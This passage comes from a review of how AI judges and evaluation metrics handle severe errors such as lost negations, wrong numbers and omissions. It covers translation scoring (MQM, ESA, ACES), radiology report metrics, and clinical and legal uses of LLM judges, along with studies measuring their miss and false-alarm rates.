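Three of the six changes also have a harmless version, such as 30 million written as "25–35 million". The next table combines the results for those three, weighted by the number of claims. The middle column shows the share of harmless versions that the model still labeled true.

| Model | Altered claims rejected | Harmless versions accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
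| GPT-5.4 Pro | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Trained on ordinary claims | 8% | 96% | 52% |
| Trained on random numbers | 88% | 59% | 73% |
| Trained on all six changes | 96% | 91% | 94% |

Training on random numbers alone made the model more likely to reject any change to a number, even a correct one. The share of altered claims it rejected rose by ten points, but it accepted just 18% of the correct ranges and did worse on average than with no training.

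Aarnes and Setty also trained models on five of the changes and tested them on the sixth. Some abilities carried over completely. A model that had seen no random numbers in training still caught 94% of them. But a model trained without wrong numbers written as words caught 62% of them, fewer than the 70% it had caught before any training. When hidden numbers were left out of training, the share caught fell to 13%, which again suggests that they are a convention the model has to memorise.

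The trained model improved most on wrong numbers close to the true value. It scored 7.5 points higher than the untrained model when the number was off by less than 10%, and 2.9 points higher when it was off by more than 100%. Aarnes and Setty argue that a model that had only learned to recognise their edits would have improved equally on errors of every size, or most on the obvious ones. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the untrained model presumably caught most of the obvious errors already, which left less room to improve on them.

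### When the evidence changes instead

In the most informative test, Aarnes and Setty did not alter the claims. They used VitaminC, which pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one from before an edit and one from after. They kept the cases where a real edit changed a number that determined whether the claim was true. This should be no harder than the first task for an evaluator that compares quantities properly.

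| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy on VitaminC | Both versions right | Accuracy on altered claims test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.0% | 84.3% | |
| Trained on altered claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| Trained on VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Trained on both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

The training that had worked well on altered claims made the model considerably worse here. Most of the new mistakes were false confirmations. The model accepted a contradicted claim in 31.5% of pairs, compared with 8.4% before training. In one case, it judged that "$24.9 million" supported the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". The model had learned to check whether two numbers were nearly equal. That was enough for the altered claims, where the wrong number had been moved away from the one in the evidence, but it fails when a claim includes "more than" or "at least". The harmless versions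 in the training data may have encouraged this habit, because they rewarded the model for accepting approximations and ranges.

A prompt that described this mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on VitaminC fixed the mistake, but the resulting model did poorly on the altered claims. Only the model trained on both kinds of data did well on both tests. The failure is worrying for medicine because limits are common in prescriptions. An evaluator that makes this mistake could accept a dose of 4.1 g when the limit in the source is "no more than 4 g".

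### Rewards from word counts

Some developers avoid training an evaluator by computing the reward from a large body of text. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, trained models to answer factual questions by rewarding each sentence according to how often its subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia. They added a reward based on whether the final answer was right. In a check of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the pair never occurred together, compared with 81% when the pair occurred together at least 20 times. The method improved all six models on all five question sets and took less than a fifth of the training time of four other methods.

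The count can't detect a lost negation, though, because the program discards the relation between subject and object. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize" and "Einstein never won the Nobel Prize" earn the same reward. The check on the final answer gives no credit for a wrong answer, but it would not detect a reversed statement in the earlier reasoning. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that false claims about familiar pairs can earn a reward. This is a larger problem for small severe errors than their overall results suggest, because such an error usually leaves the subject and object in place.

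### How to test a repair

The VitaminC result would have been easy to miss, because the trained model looked nearly perfect on new claims with the familiar kinds of change. A fair test therefore needs at least one kind of error that the training left out, preferably one in a different place, such as the source instead of the candidate. For example, a metric trained on swapped digits could be tested on wrong units or numbers written as words.

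Natural errors are also necessary, because planted ones can be easier to find, as Malik and colleagues saw with reward models. Two language models generate all of SMAUG's wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings, and a program with a short list of grammatical rules produces some of NegBLEURT's negations. A metric could learn the patterns typical of these models or rules. Choosing among sampled translations, as Amrhein and Sennrich did, is a good alternative to collecting errors by hand, because the wrong numbers are the translation model's own mistakes.

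The test should also include harmless changes of about the same size, to catch a model like the one trained on random numbers. The comparison should use the same model before training as its baseline, which the NegBLEURT table doesn't do, and should cover several training runs. Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment once, as did Aarnes and Setty. One run is probably enough to show a jump from 9% to 98%, but not a difference of two or three points.

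Of the repairs described here, only the one for numerical claims was tested in all these ways, and it failed on the natural revisions until Aarnes and Setty trained on those too. The model trained on both collections has not yet been tested on a third set of natural errors, so it may still miss some kinds. Claims that depend on converting units or subtracting dates would be a good test, since neither was among the six changes.

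## Scoring errors by their severity

An evaluator that detects a missing "not" still needs a rule for how many points to deduct. In translation, the usual rule comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which people list a translation's errors and a formula converts the list into a score. Many neural metrics learn from these scores, so the formula affects which errors they penalize heavily.

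### How MQM adds up errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out the version that became standard. Professional translators go through a document one segment at a time, and each segment gets its score in four steps:

1. The annotator highlights every error, up to a limit of five. If there are more, the annotator marks the five most severe.
2. The annotator gives each error a type, such as mistranslation, omission or punctuation.
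3. The annotator grades each error as major (a real error of translation or grammar), minor (a small imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste).
4. A program adds up the weights of the errors and averages the totals of the different annotators.

A major error has a weight of 5, a minor error 1 and a neutral error 0, except that minor punctuation errors count 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

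Suppose a leaflet should read: "You should not take these tablets if you are pregnant. Keep them in a dry place, and ask your doctor if you have any questions." One translation is awkward: "You should not ingest these tablets if you find yourself pregnant. Preserve them in a place that is dry, and direct any questions that you hold to your doctor." Another is fluent but begins, "You should take these tablets if you are pregnant."

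An annotator might mark six minor errors in the awkward translation ("ingest", "find yourself", "preserve", "a place that is dry", "direct" and "that you hold"), for a total of 6. The fluent translation has one major error, for a total of 5. Lower scores are better, so the fluent translation ranks higher under MQM, even though it tells pregnant women to take the tablets.

The lost "not" matters even less in a comparison of whole systems. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, the two best machine translation systems averaged 2.02 and 2.25 error points per segment. One lost "not" in every hundred segments adds 0.05 to the average, so the leading system could have lost a "not" in four more segments per hundred and still come first.

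The result for the leaflet depends on giving major errors a weight of 5. With a weight of 10, which the MQM standard recommended, the lost "not" would have scored worse than the six awkward phrases. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell systems apart, neither of which concerns harm to a reader.

### Critical tiers and vetoes

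Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context, and they expected annotators to find the line between major and critical highly subjective. Others kept it, including *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), which studies how well translations of user-generated content preserve emotion and gives minor, major and critical errors weights of 1, 5 and 10.

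A developer can also use a veto, under which any critical error fails the text regardless of its other merits. For the two leaflets, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Six awkward phrases | Lost "not" | Minor errors needed to outweigh the lost "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major 5, no critical level | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Critical 10 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Critical 25 | 6 | 25 | 26 |
| Veto | 6 | Fails | No number is enough |

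With any finite weight on severe errors, enough clumsy phrases can still outweigh a reversed instruction, and 26 minor errors are not unusual in a long document. A veto, which fails any document with a reported critical error, avoids this problem but makes false alarms much more damaging. If an evaluator wrongly reports a critical error in 1% of sound segments, and its mistakes are independent, it would fail 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of sound documents with a hundred segments.

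### What Error Span Annotation leaves out

Since 2024, WMT has mostly used a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). As *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the annotator first highlights the errors and grades their severity, then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the score to the highlighted errors, and the annotator doesn't record error types. The WMT26 annotators used only two severity grades, minor and major.

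A metric trained to predict these grades can't learn that a lost "not" is worse than another major error, because both have the same label. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer also can't give negations a higher weight, because the data don't identify them. MQM's error types would help only a little. The types in the WMT23 data, which Almaghout and colleagues list, include the formats of dates, names and currencies, but an annotator would most likely file a wrong dose under mistranslation, along with every other wrong word.

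The score from 0 to 100 may contain some of the missing information, since an annotator can give 20 to a text that has lost a "not" and 75 to a text with a different major error. Researchers could check whether annotators do this by comparing the scores of segments with exactly one major error.

The annotators also miss many severe errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT and grade their severity from 1 to 5. One linguist found 65.3% of the errors that another had graded 4 or 5, while the original WMT annotators found only 26.6%. The WMT annotators were usually right when they graded an error as severe, so their labels would give a metric good examples of severe errors to train on. But many more severe errors would be left unmarked in the training data, as if they were acceptable.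 The comparison slightly favors the linguists, who saw two translations of each text side by side, but less expert annotators who saw one at a time still found 49.8%.

ESA does include one veto, which requires annotators to give a score of 0 to a translation in the wrong language or regional variety. In the WMT25 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Almaghout and colleagues found that annotators agreed almost perfectly on these translations, while four language models gave the same translations high scores even though their prompt included the rule. So people can apply a veto consistently when the condition is clear, but stating the rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge will apply it.

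### The weights in ACES

Severity weights also appear in tests of metrics. Moghe and colleagues combine a metric's results on ten categories of error into one score for ACES, their challenge set. With τ for the Kendall-like score on each category, the formula is

The ACES score rates a machine translation metric by a weighted sum of its Kendall-like τ correlations on ten error categories, with larger weights for more severe errors. Addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation and undertranslation each have a weight of 5. Untranslated text, do-not-translate errors, real-world knowledge errors and wrong language each have a weight of 1, and punctuation has a weight of 0.1.

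Overtranslation makes the meaning too specific, and undertranslation makes it too general. The "do-not-translate" items contain text, such as a song title, that should stay in the original language. The score ranges from −29.1 to 29.1.

The weights come from MQM, but Moghe and colleagues didn't assign them by harm alone. They count a translation in the wrong language as minor because a language-detection program can easily catch it, and they give real-world knowledge a low weight because they don't expect metrics to capture it. The formula also treats mistranslation as a single category of over 24,000 items, so a metric could fail every item with a wrong number and lose only a small part of its score.

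The weight given to wrong-language errors affects which metric ranks first. KG-BERTScore led the 2022 metrics with a score of 17.5, ahead of a version of MetricX with 17.2. If wrong-language errors had a weight of 5 instead of 1, the scores would be about 18.7 and 19.3, and MetricX would lead.

*In the Blind* offers some evidence for Moghe and colleagues' reasoning. It describes a program that used neural metrics to choose among candidate translations. About 145 of the 3,277 documents the program chose were in the wrong language, and adding a penalty based on a language detector removed all of them. A low weight for wrong-language output is therefore reasonable for a developer who runs such a detector, but not for one who relies on the metric alone.

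### Finding translation errors before weighing them

Some metrics list the errors in a translation, as a human annotator would. xCOMET predicts an overall score and also marks stretches of text as minor, major or critical errors, so critical errors can be counted without human annotators. *In the Blind* uses these counts to choose between candidate translations with nearly the same MetricX score, keeping the one with the fewest critical errors. The number of critical errors in the chosen translations fell from 5,196 to 4,129, while the average MetricX score was practically unchanged.

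This rule is much safer than a veto, because a false alarm can only replace one translation with another that scored about as well. But xCOMET both marked the errors and supplied the final count, so the one-fifth drop in marked errors doesn't show that actual errors fell by as much. In Popov and colleagues' test, the largest version of xCOMET found only 33.5% of the severe errors, about half as many as a human expert, and only 36.8% of the errors it graded as severe matched an expert's.

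*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents GemSpanEval, a language model fine-tuned to list each error in a translation with its severity and type. GemSpanEval doesn't score the translation, but a developer could calculate a score by applying MQM weights to the listed errors. It agreed with human annotators about as well as xCOMET did, with an average F1 of 20.3 out of 100 compared with xCOMET's 20.5.

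This F1 score counts characters, so longer errors carry more weight. Juraska and colleagues trained the model to quote the surrounding words when the marked text, such as a short common word, appears more than once. Such errors made up 22% of the errors it marked in its competition entry but only 5% of the marked characters, and locating them correctly raised F1 in one language pair by 0.08 points. The WMT25 rules also gave half credit for finding an error but assigning it the wrong severity, and, as Guttmann and colleagues point out, they ignored errors with no text to mark in the translation. An omitted "not" would therefore not affect the score unless the annotator had marked the words around the gap.

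Prompted language models now do much better on severe errors. Popov and colleagues combined the error lists of three models. The combined list included 82.0% of the severe errors, compared with 65.3% for a human expert, and had slightly higher precision. An error counted as found even if the models graded it as minor, so the result doesn't show that they would have deducted enough for severe errors. When choosing the better of two translations by MQM score, the combined system was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for an expert.

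### Contradictions and graded findings in radiology

Metrics for radiology reports define severity more strictly than metrics for translation do. The table below compares three that use language models. The last column gives Kendall's τ on ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists counted the errors. τ is 1 when a metric ranks the reports exactly as the radiologists' error counts do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

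| Metric | Scoring rule | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Based on a count of clinically significant errors in six categories | 0.63 |
| RadSEM | 0.9 × F1 for abnormal findings + 0.1 × F1 for normal findings | Not measured |
| RadMatch | Number of errors in findings above the "routine" tier | 0.79 |

Radiologists agreed with each other at 0.81. Both that figure and the 0.79 for RadMatch's error count cover all errors, including routine ones.

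Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, split both reports into short statements that each give one finding at one site. A language model then pairs the statements that match. It must not pair two statements that can't both be true, so "effusion" gets no credit for resembling "no effusion". If M is the credit for matched statements and U the number of unmatched statements in both reports, then

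F1 = 2M / (2M + U).

In one example, the generated report matches four abnormal findings but negates two others, a mild curvature of the spine and a prominent part of the aorta. F1 is 8/10, or 0.80, for abnormal findings and 30/32, or 0.94, for normal ones, so the RadSEM score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.81. The score would be the same if the two negated findings were a collapsed lung and a tumour. RadSEM penalizes contradictions strictly, but its weights depend only on whether a finding is abnormal, not on how dangerous it is.

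In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RadSEM scored a harmless rewording above one that reversed the meaning in 597 of 599 cases, and GREEN did so in 587. With whole reports, RadSEM gave a lower score in 95% of cases where one abnormal finding had been changed to normal, compared with 54% for GREEN. Yang and colleagues counted ties as failures, so GREEN's 54% isn't quite the same as guessing. The test favours RadSEM because they made the errors by editing the same kind of short statements that RadSEM compares. Radiologists did not systematically check the results.

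RadMatch grades each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine according to how quickly a doctor would need to act. Corbière and colleagues let the grade depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. RadSEM would treat the same omission as one missing normal finding. In an otherwise perfect report with 16 normal findings and at least one abnormal one, the omission would lower the score by 0.003 points.

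When the two reports disagree about a finding, RadMatch uses the higher of the two severity grades, so denying an urgent finding is an urgent error even though the denial looks like a routine normal statement. The main score counts the errors graded notable or higher without weighting them by severity, so a missed clot counts the same as a missed 7 mm gallbladder polyp.

The grades improve agreement with radiologists. On 300 CT reports, RadMatch's count of significant errors correlated with the radiologists' count of significant errors at τ = 0.45, compared with 0.38 for its count of all errors. But the same language model reached 0.42 when a single prompt asked it for the number of significant errors. The main advantage of the separate steps is that a radiologist can check each decision.

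### Does weighting solve the problem?

Weighting helps only with errors that the evaluator finds. The average deduction for a severe error is the share of such errors it finds multiplied by the points it deducts for each. xCOMET finds about one third of severe errors, so raising the weight from 5 to 25 would raise the average deduction from 1.7 to 8.4 points, assuming it correctly graded the severity of every error it found. But about two-thirds of the texts with a severe error would still lose no points for it.

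When an evaluator finds an error, the scoring rule can strongly affect whether that error is flagged. In Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught far more omissions than setting a threshold on the share of facts covered.

Severity is hard to agree on, however. Two radiologists who read the same CT reports had a τ of 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Corbière and colleagues had used a language model to plant errors, all meant to be significant, but of the errors the radiologists recorded, they rated only 29% significant. RadMatch tends to overrate severity. When radiologists checked 100 errors it had labelled significant, they lowered the grade of 25 and raised the grade of only 10.

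Agreement is also limited in translation. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which is still better than for simpler rating schemes. In Almaghout and colleagues' results for WMT25, as in those for WMT23, agreement was better on major errors than on minor ones. For major errors, F1 was 0.32 between two people and 0.21 or 0.22 between language models and people. For minor errors, it was 0.23 between two people and 0.12 to 0.16 between models and people. The better agreement on major errors is mildly encouraging for a scheme that gives them most of the weight.

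The weights can be criticised as arbitrary, and one response is to test whether they give consistent rankings. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* drew two random sets of 5,000 items, scored them with several sets of weights, and repeated this 1,000 times. The weights 1, 5 and 10 gave the most consistent rankings. But consistency is a poor guide to harm, because giving a rare error a high weight makes rankings vary more from sample to sample. The test therefore tends to favour low weights for errors that are both rare and dangerous.

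A better reply is that the list of errors matters more than the weights. Freitag and colleagues argue that once annotators have marked the errors, anyone can calculate a different score for each purpose. This answers much of the objection that severity depends on use, since a hospital and a publisher of novels could apply different weights to the same annotations. Reweighting works only if the annotations are detailed enough, which is a reason for WMT to record error types again and to add a label for reversed meanings and wrong quantities.

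The objection about harmless variation is harder to answer, because an evaluator that mistakes a rewording for a severe error does more damage as severe errors are given more weight. Several LLM judges made this mistake often on X-ray reports. False alarms can also do harm when another program acts on them. *In the Blind* reports that when GPT-5.5 was asked to repair translations using the errors xCOMET had marked, it rewrote 99.9% of the documents and lost some correct details. Using severity only to break ties limits this damage, but then a severe error has no effect when the flawed translation is clearly ahead on overall score.

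## Using AI judges where a missed error does harm

An AI judge that misses many severe errors can still be useful, depending on how people use its scores. A hospital, court or translation agency can use an AI judge in four ways, and each depends on a different measurement.

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | How closely the judge's score gaps between systems match the gaps in human scores |
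| Estimating an error rate | The shares of correct and of wrong outputs that the judge passes |
| Flagging outputs for people to check | Detection rate and false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, and how common flawed outputs are |
| Approving outputs that no person will check | The miss rate for each kind of severe error |

Paired accuracy isn't in the table because in all four uses the judge sees outputs without their correct twins.

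### Ranking systems

A judge's errors matter least when it is used only to rank systems. A judge that scores every system five points too high still ranks them correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge's errors favour one system, such as one that writes fluently but drops negations.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) remove this bias by having people score a small random sample of the outputs. Suppose a metric puts system A 2.0 points ahead of system B over 9,500 segments. On another 500 segments, the metric puts A 1.8 points ahead, but human scores put it only 0.5 ahead. The metric overstates A's lead by 1.3 points, so the corrected lead is 0.7. The full method also weights the metric, giving a poor one less influence. The corrected lead is right on average however bad the metric is, and a good metric makes it more precise. The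 share of human annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score gaps and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%.

This helps less with rare errors. If system A drops a "not" in 1% of segments, the 500 segments that people score would contain about five of these errors on average, but could easily contain two or eight. A metric that ignores negation doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A developer who cares about lost negations would do better to have people score extra sentences whose source contains a negation.

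### Estimating an error rate

The share of outputs that a judge passes is not the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the difference using the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. (Specificity here is the detection rate, and sensitivity is one minus the false-alarm rate.) If t is the true share of correct outputs, then

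observed pass rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 95% of all outputs, and it passes 98% of correct outputs (sensitivity 0.98) and rejects 40% of wrong ones (specificity 0.40). The share of outputs that are correct is then 0.35/0.38, or about 92%, so about 8% are wrong, although the judge rejected only 5%.

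People have to label a calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the specificity of 0.40 was measured on 50 wrong outputs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.54, which puts the error rate between about 6% and 12%. The formula is useless when the judge is barely better than chance. For the best of the eight ordinary designs that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes, the denominator for omissions would be only 0.935 + 0.083 − 1 = 0.018, so a change of one percentage point in the pass rate would move the estimate by about 55 percentage points.

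Lee and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of human labels, a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough, and none of the judges they tested on chatbot answers was. The method of Gao and colleagues can't do worse than human scores alone if its weight is ideal, but it requires human scores from a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues' correction also works with labels from a set where wrong outputs are more or less common, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. An organisation that can label a random sample of its own outputs probably doesn't need to accept the extra imprecision of that correction.

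An average specificity can also hide a complete failure on one type of error. Suppose a judge rejects 2% of correct outputs, and the calibration set has 50 outputs with altered facts, of which it rejects 39, and 50 with omissions, of which it rejects one. Its average specificity is 40%, but it rejects outputs with omissions no more often than correct ones, so its verdict carries no information about omissions.

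The estimate is then wrong whenever the mix of errors changes. If omissions make up 80% of the errors in live outputs, the judge's real specificity is about 17%. If 8% of outputs were wrong, the judge would pass 96.8% of all outputs, and the formula with a specificity of 40% would give an error rate of 3.2% instead of 8%.

Lee and colleagues suggest correcting separately within groups, such as short and long responses, and then averaging. This works for anything known in advance, like the language or type of document, but nobody knows an output's error type before checking it. A developer could instead ask the judge a separate question about each type of error and measure the sensitivity and specificity of each answer. For the omissions in this example, the denominator would be 0.98 + 0.02 − 1 = 0, so no correction could recover the ones the judge doesn't detect.

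### Flagging notes for a clinician

The best single prompt in the study of clinical notes detected 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 notes have a serious omission and these rates hold, the result is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious omission | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Sound | 56 | 844 | 900 |
| All notes | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Two in five of the 93 flagged notes have an omission, compared with one in ten notes overall. But the notes that pass are not much safer than the full set, since 7% of them still have an omission.

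The benefit therefore depends on whether clinicians still read the notes the judge does not flag. Suppose they catch 30% of omissions without help, in line with the study where physicians caught a quarter to a third of planted errors. If they read every note and the flags lead them to all 37 flagged omissions, they will find about 56 of the 100. If they read only the flagged notes, they will find 37, only seven more than the 30 they would have found without the judge.

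These rates come from a benchmark, so a hospital can't apply them to live notes without adjusting them. At the rates measured on real scribe notes, the same prompt would catch 85 of the 100 omissions but flag 398 sound notes, so clinicians would have to check almost half of all notes. The hospital would need to set the threshold using its own notes and have people check the notes the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

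### Physicians and translated discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians rated the translations and found that 13 failed to convey the meaning correctly and nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

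Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty of them saw a quality label based on COMET-QE, a metric that compares the translation with the source. The other 35 saw a back-translation of the Chinese into English by Google Translate.

The labels improved decisions overall. On a measure that adds points for confident right decisions and subtracts them for confident wrong ones, physicians with labels scored 19.6, up from 11.2 without help. Those with back-translations barely improved, from 7.9 to 8.6. But on the dangerous sentences, physicians with back-translations did better than those with labels. For an instruction to take two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a label. For a sentence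 about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Of the nine risky translations, COMET-QE gave two its top label, "consistent" with the source. It gave five the middle label, which indicated to physicians that the translation kept most of the meaning. That may be true of a sentence with one wrong word, but it doesn't help a physician decide whether the sentence is safe. The labels also depended on tiny differences in score. The middle label covered scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1.

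In the experiment, the one translation that the bilingual physicians rated life-threatening, about epilepsy medicines, got the lowest quality estimation label, and 80% of the physicians who saw that label withheld the translation. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that quality estimation fails to detect the most clinically severe errors.

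Physicians who saw back-translations did worse on the good translations, so back-translation may also have worked partly by making them more suspicious in general. Suspicion helps when nine of 28 sentences are risky, but in an earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, only 8% of sentences translated into Chinese and 2% of those translated into Spanish carried a risk of significant harm. At those rates, equally suspicious physicians would withhold sound instructions from many more patients for each harmful instruction they stopped.

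Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar experiment with newer tools. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a neighbour. Ten of the 20 translations were safe and ten needed review. Participants saw one of four aids: a back-translation, a short explanation by Llama 3 70B, errors highlighted by xCOMET, or a table of questions and answers. A language model made the table by writing two or three questions about the source and answering them once from the source and once from the back-translation.

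Every aid except the highlights improved people's decisions, and the table helped most. The highlights may have failed partly because xCOMET misses many severe errors, and when it found none, participants read that the AI had not detected any errors. The table shows when the source and translation give different numbers, but only if one of the questions asks about the number. Participants were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

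### Approving outputs without a human check

If nobody will read an output after the judge passes it, the miss rate for each kind of severe error has to be very low, and showing this takes a lot of testing. A judge that catches all 50 wrong doses in a test could still have a miss rate of almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Lost negations, swapped names and omissions would each need a separate test of the same size.

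A legal exam in Poland shows how badly wrong an AI judge's approval can be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the drafts, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

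| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three drafts, by GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik. It scored them within five points of each other, although the committee considered Bielik's far worse than the other two. GPT-4o and the committee disagreed almost entirely about substance. For language, the committee gave the GPT-4.1 and Claude drafts 7 out of 10 each, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8.

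The evidence is limited to three drafts on one case, graded by a model that developers have long since replaced. The drafts were weak throughout, so this was not a test of small errors. But some faults were legally serious despite being small in wording, such as a citation of an article that doesn't exist, the wrong number of judges on the panel, and a judgment dated before the appeal. Karp and colleagues report that the drafts initially looked legally valid even to the committee, whose members found the faults when they read closely.

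In American healthcare, the law already prohibits relying on an AI judge alone to approve many translations. As of 20 July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Ten Takeaways From Long-Awaited Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* (2024), the government issued the rule on 26 April 2024, to take effect in stages from 5 July. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money.

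Discharge instructions almost certainly meet at least one of these conditions. A translator could use a judge to decide where to look first, but the judge's approval can't replace the review. A physician who doesn't read the patient's language can't replace it by checking a back-translation either. The provision covers only machine translation, so it doesn't require anyone to check an English note drafted by an AI scribe.

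### What a safety argument would need

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, ask what evidence would justify relying on a judge for a task where mistakes can be fatal. In their example, one language model plays an anaesthetist and writes a summary of a patient's risks before surgery. Others play specialists and write their own summaries. A judge compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100, with 30% of the weight on critical items.

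A weighted average isn't enough to guard against missing a critical item. In their system, one such miss limits that part of the score to 0.40, but an otherwise excellent summary could still get around 80 overall, which counts as medium agreement. The system therefore also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person.

The cap works only if a specialist model detects the risk. Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years, and anaesthetists routinely give such levels. If both models miss an old bleomycin treatment in the record, their summaries agree, the score is high and nobody checks further. Clegg and colleagues give no detection rates, so their example shows how such a system could fail but not how often it would.

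They also object to scores whose calculation nobody can trace. The model they used described its coverage score as a simple ratio, but the prompt it had written for the judge contained no such formula. They want ordinary code to do the arithmetic. This is sensible and easy, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of checking whether the judge matched the right items.

### Scale and consistency against shared mistakes

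The main reason to use judges is that people can check so little. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert labelling as slow and expensive, while a judge can read every output. Where studies compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, although it varied a lot between tasks. Judges can also be fairly consistent. The eight designs tested on clinical notes gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeated runs. Human reviewers also miss many errors, like the WMT annotators who found only about a quarter of severe translation errors.

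The drawback of consistency is that a judge that misses one way of leaving out an allergy will miss it in every note, at every hospital that uses the judge, whereas one clinician will sometimes catch what another misses. The judge may also share weaknesses with the model whose work it checks, and its average agreement with experts is a poor measure of how well it catches rare errors.

People and judges may not catch each other's misses either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, and the experiment tested images, not text. If a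 verdict of "no errors found" has a similar effect, a judge would make reviewers worse at finding the errors it misses. Testing this requires comparing people who use a judge with people who don't, which agreement studies don't do.

### Which remedies help

Planting errors in an organisation's own documents is the most direct way to find out what a judge misses. In *How we evaluate our LLM judge*, Forus describes doing this with a judge that checks answers on insurance forms against patients' records. The company runs the judge on correct answers to measure false alarms, then changes about 30% of the answers on each form and runs it again to measure how many of the errors it catches. Since the records stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the changed answers.

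In one case, Forus changed a diagnosis from Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis. The judge flagged both the diagnosis and an unchanged answer about symptoms that no longer fitted it. Forus counts the two kinds of flag separately, because otherwise a judge could get credit for catching an error when it had flagged only an answer that the error made inconsistent. Forus publishes no detection rates and says that real mistakes are subtler than its planted ones. An audit like this is better at showing that a judge is unsafe than that it is safe. It should report each type of error separately, for the reasons that apply to specificity.

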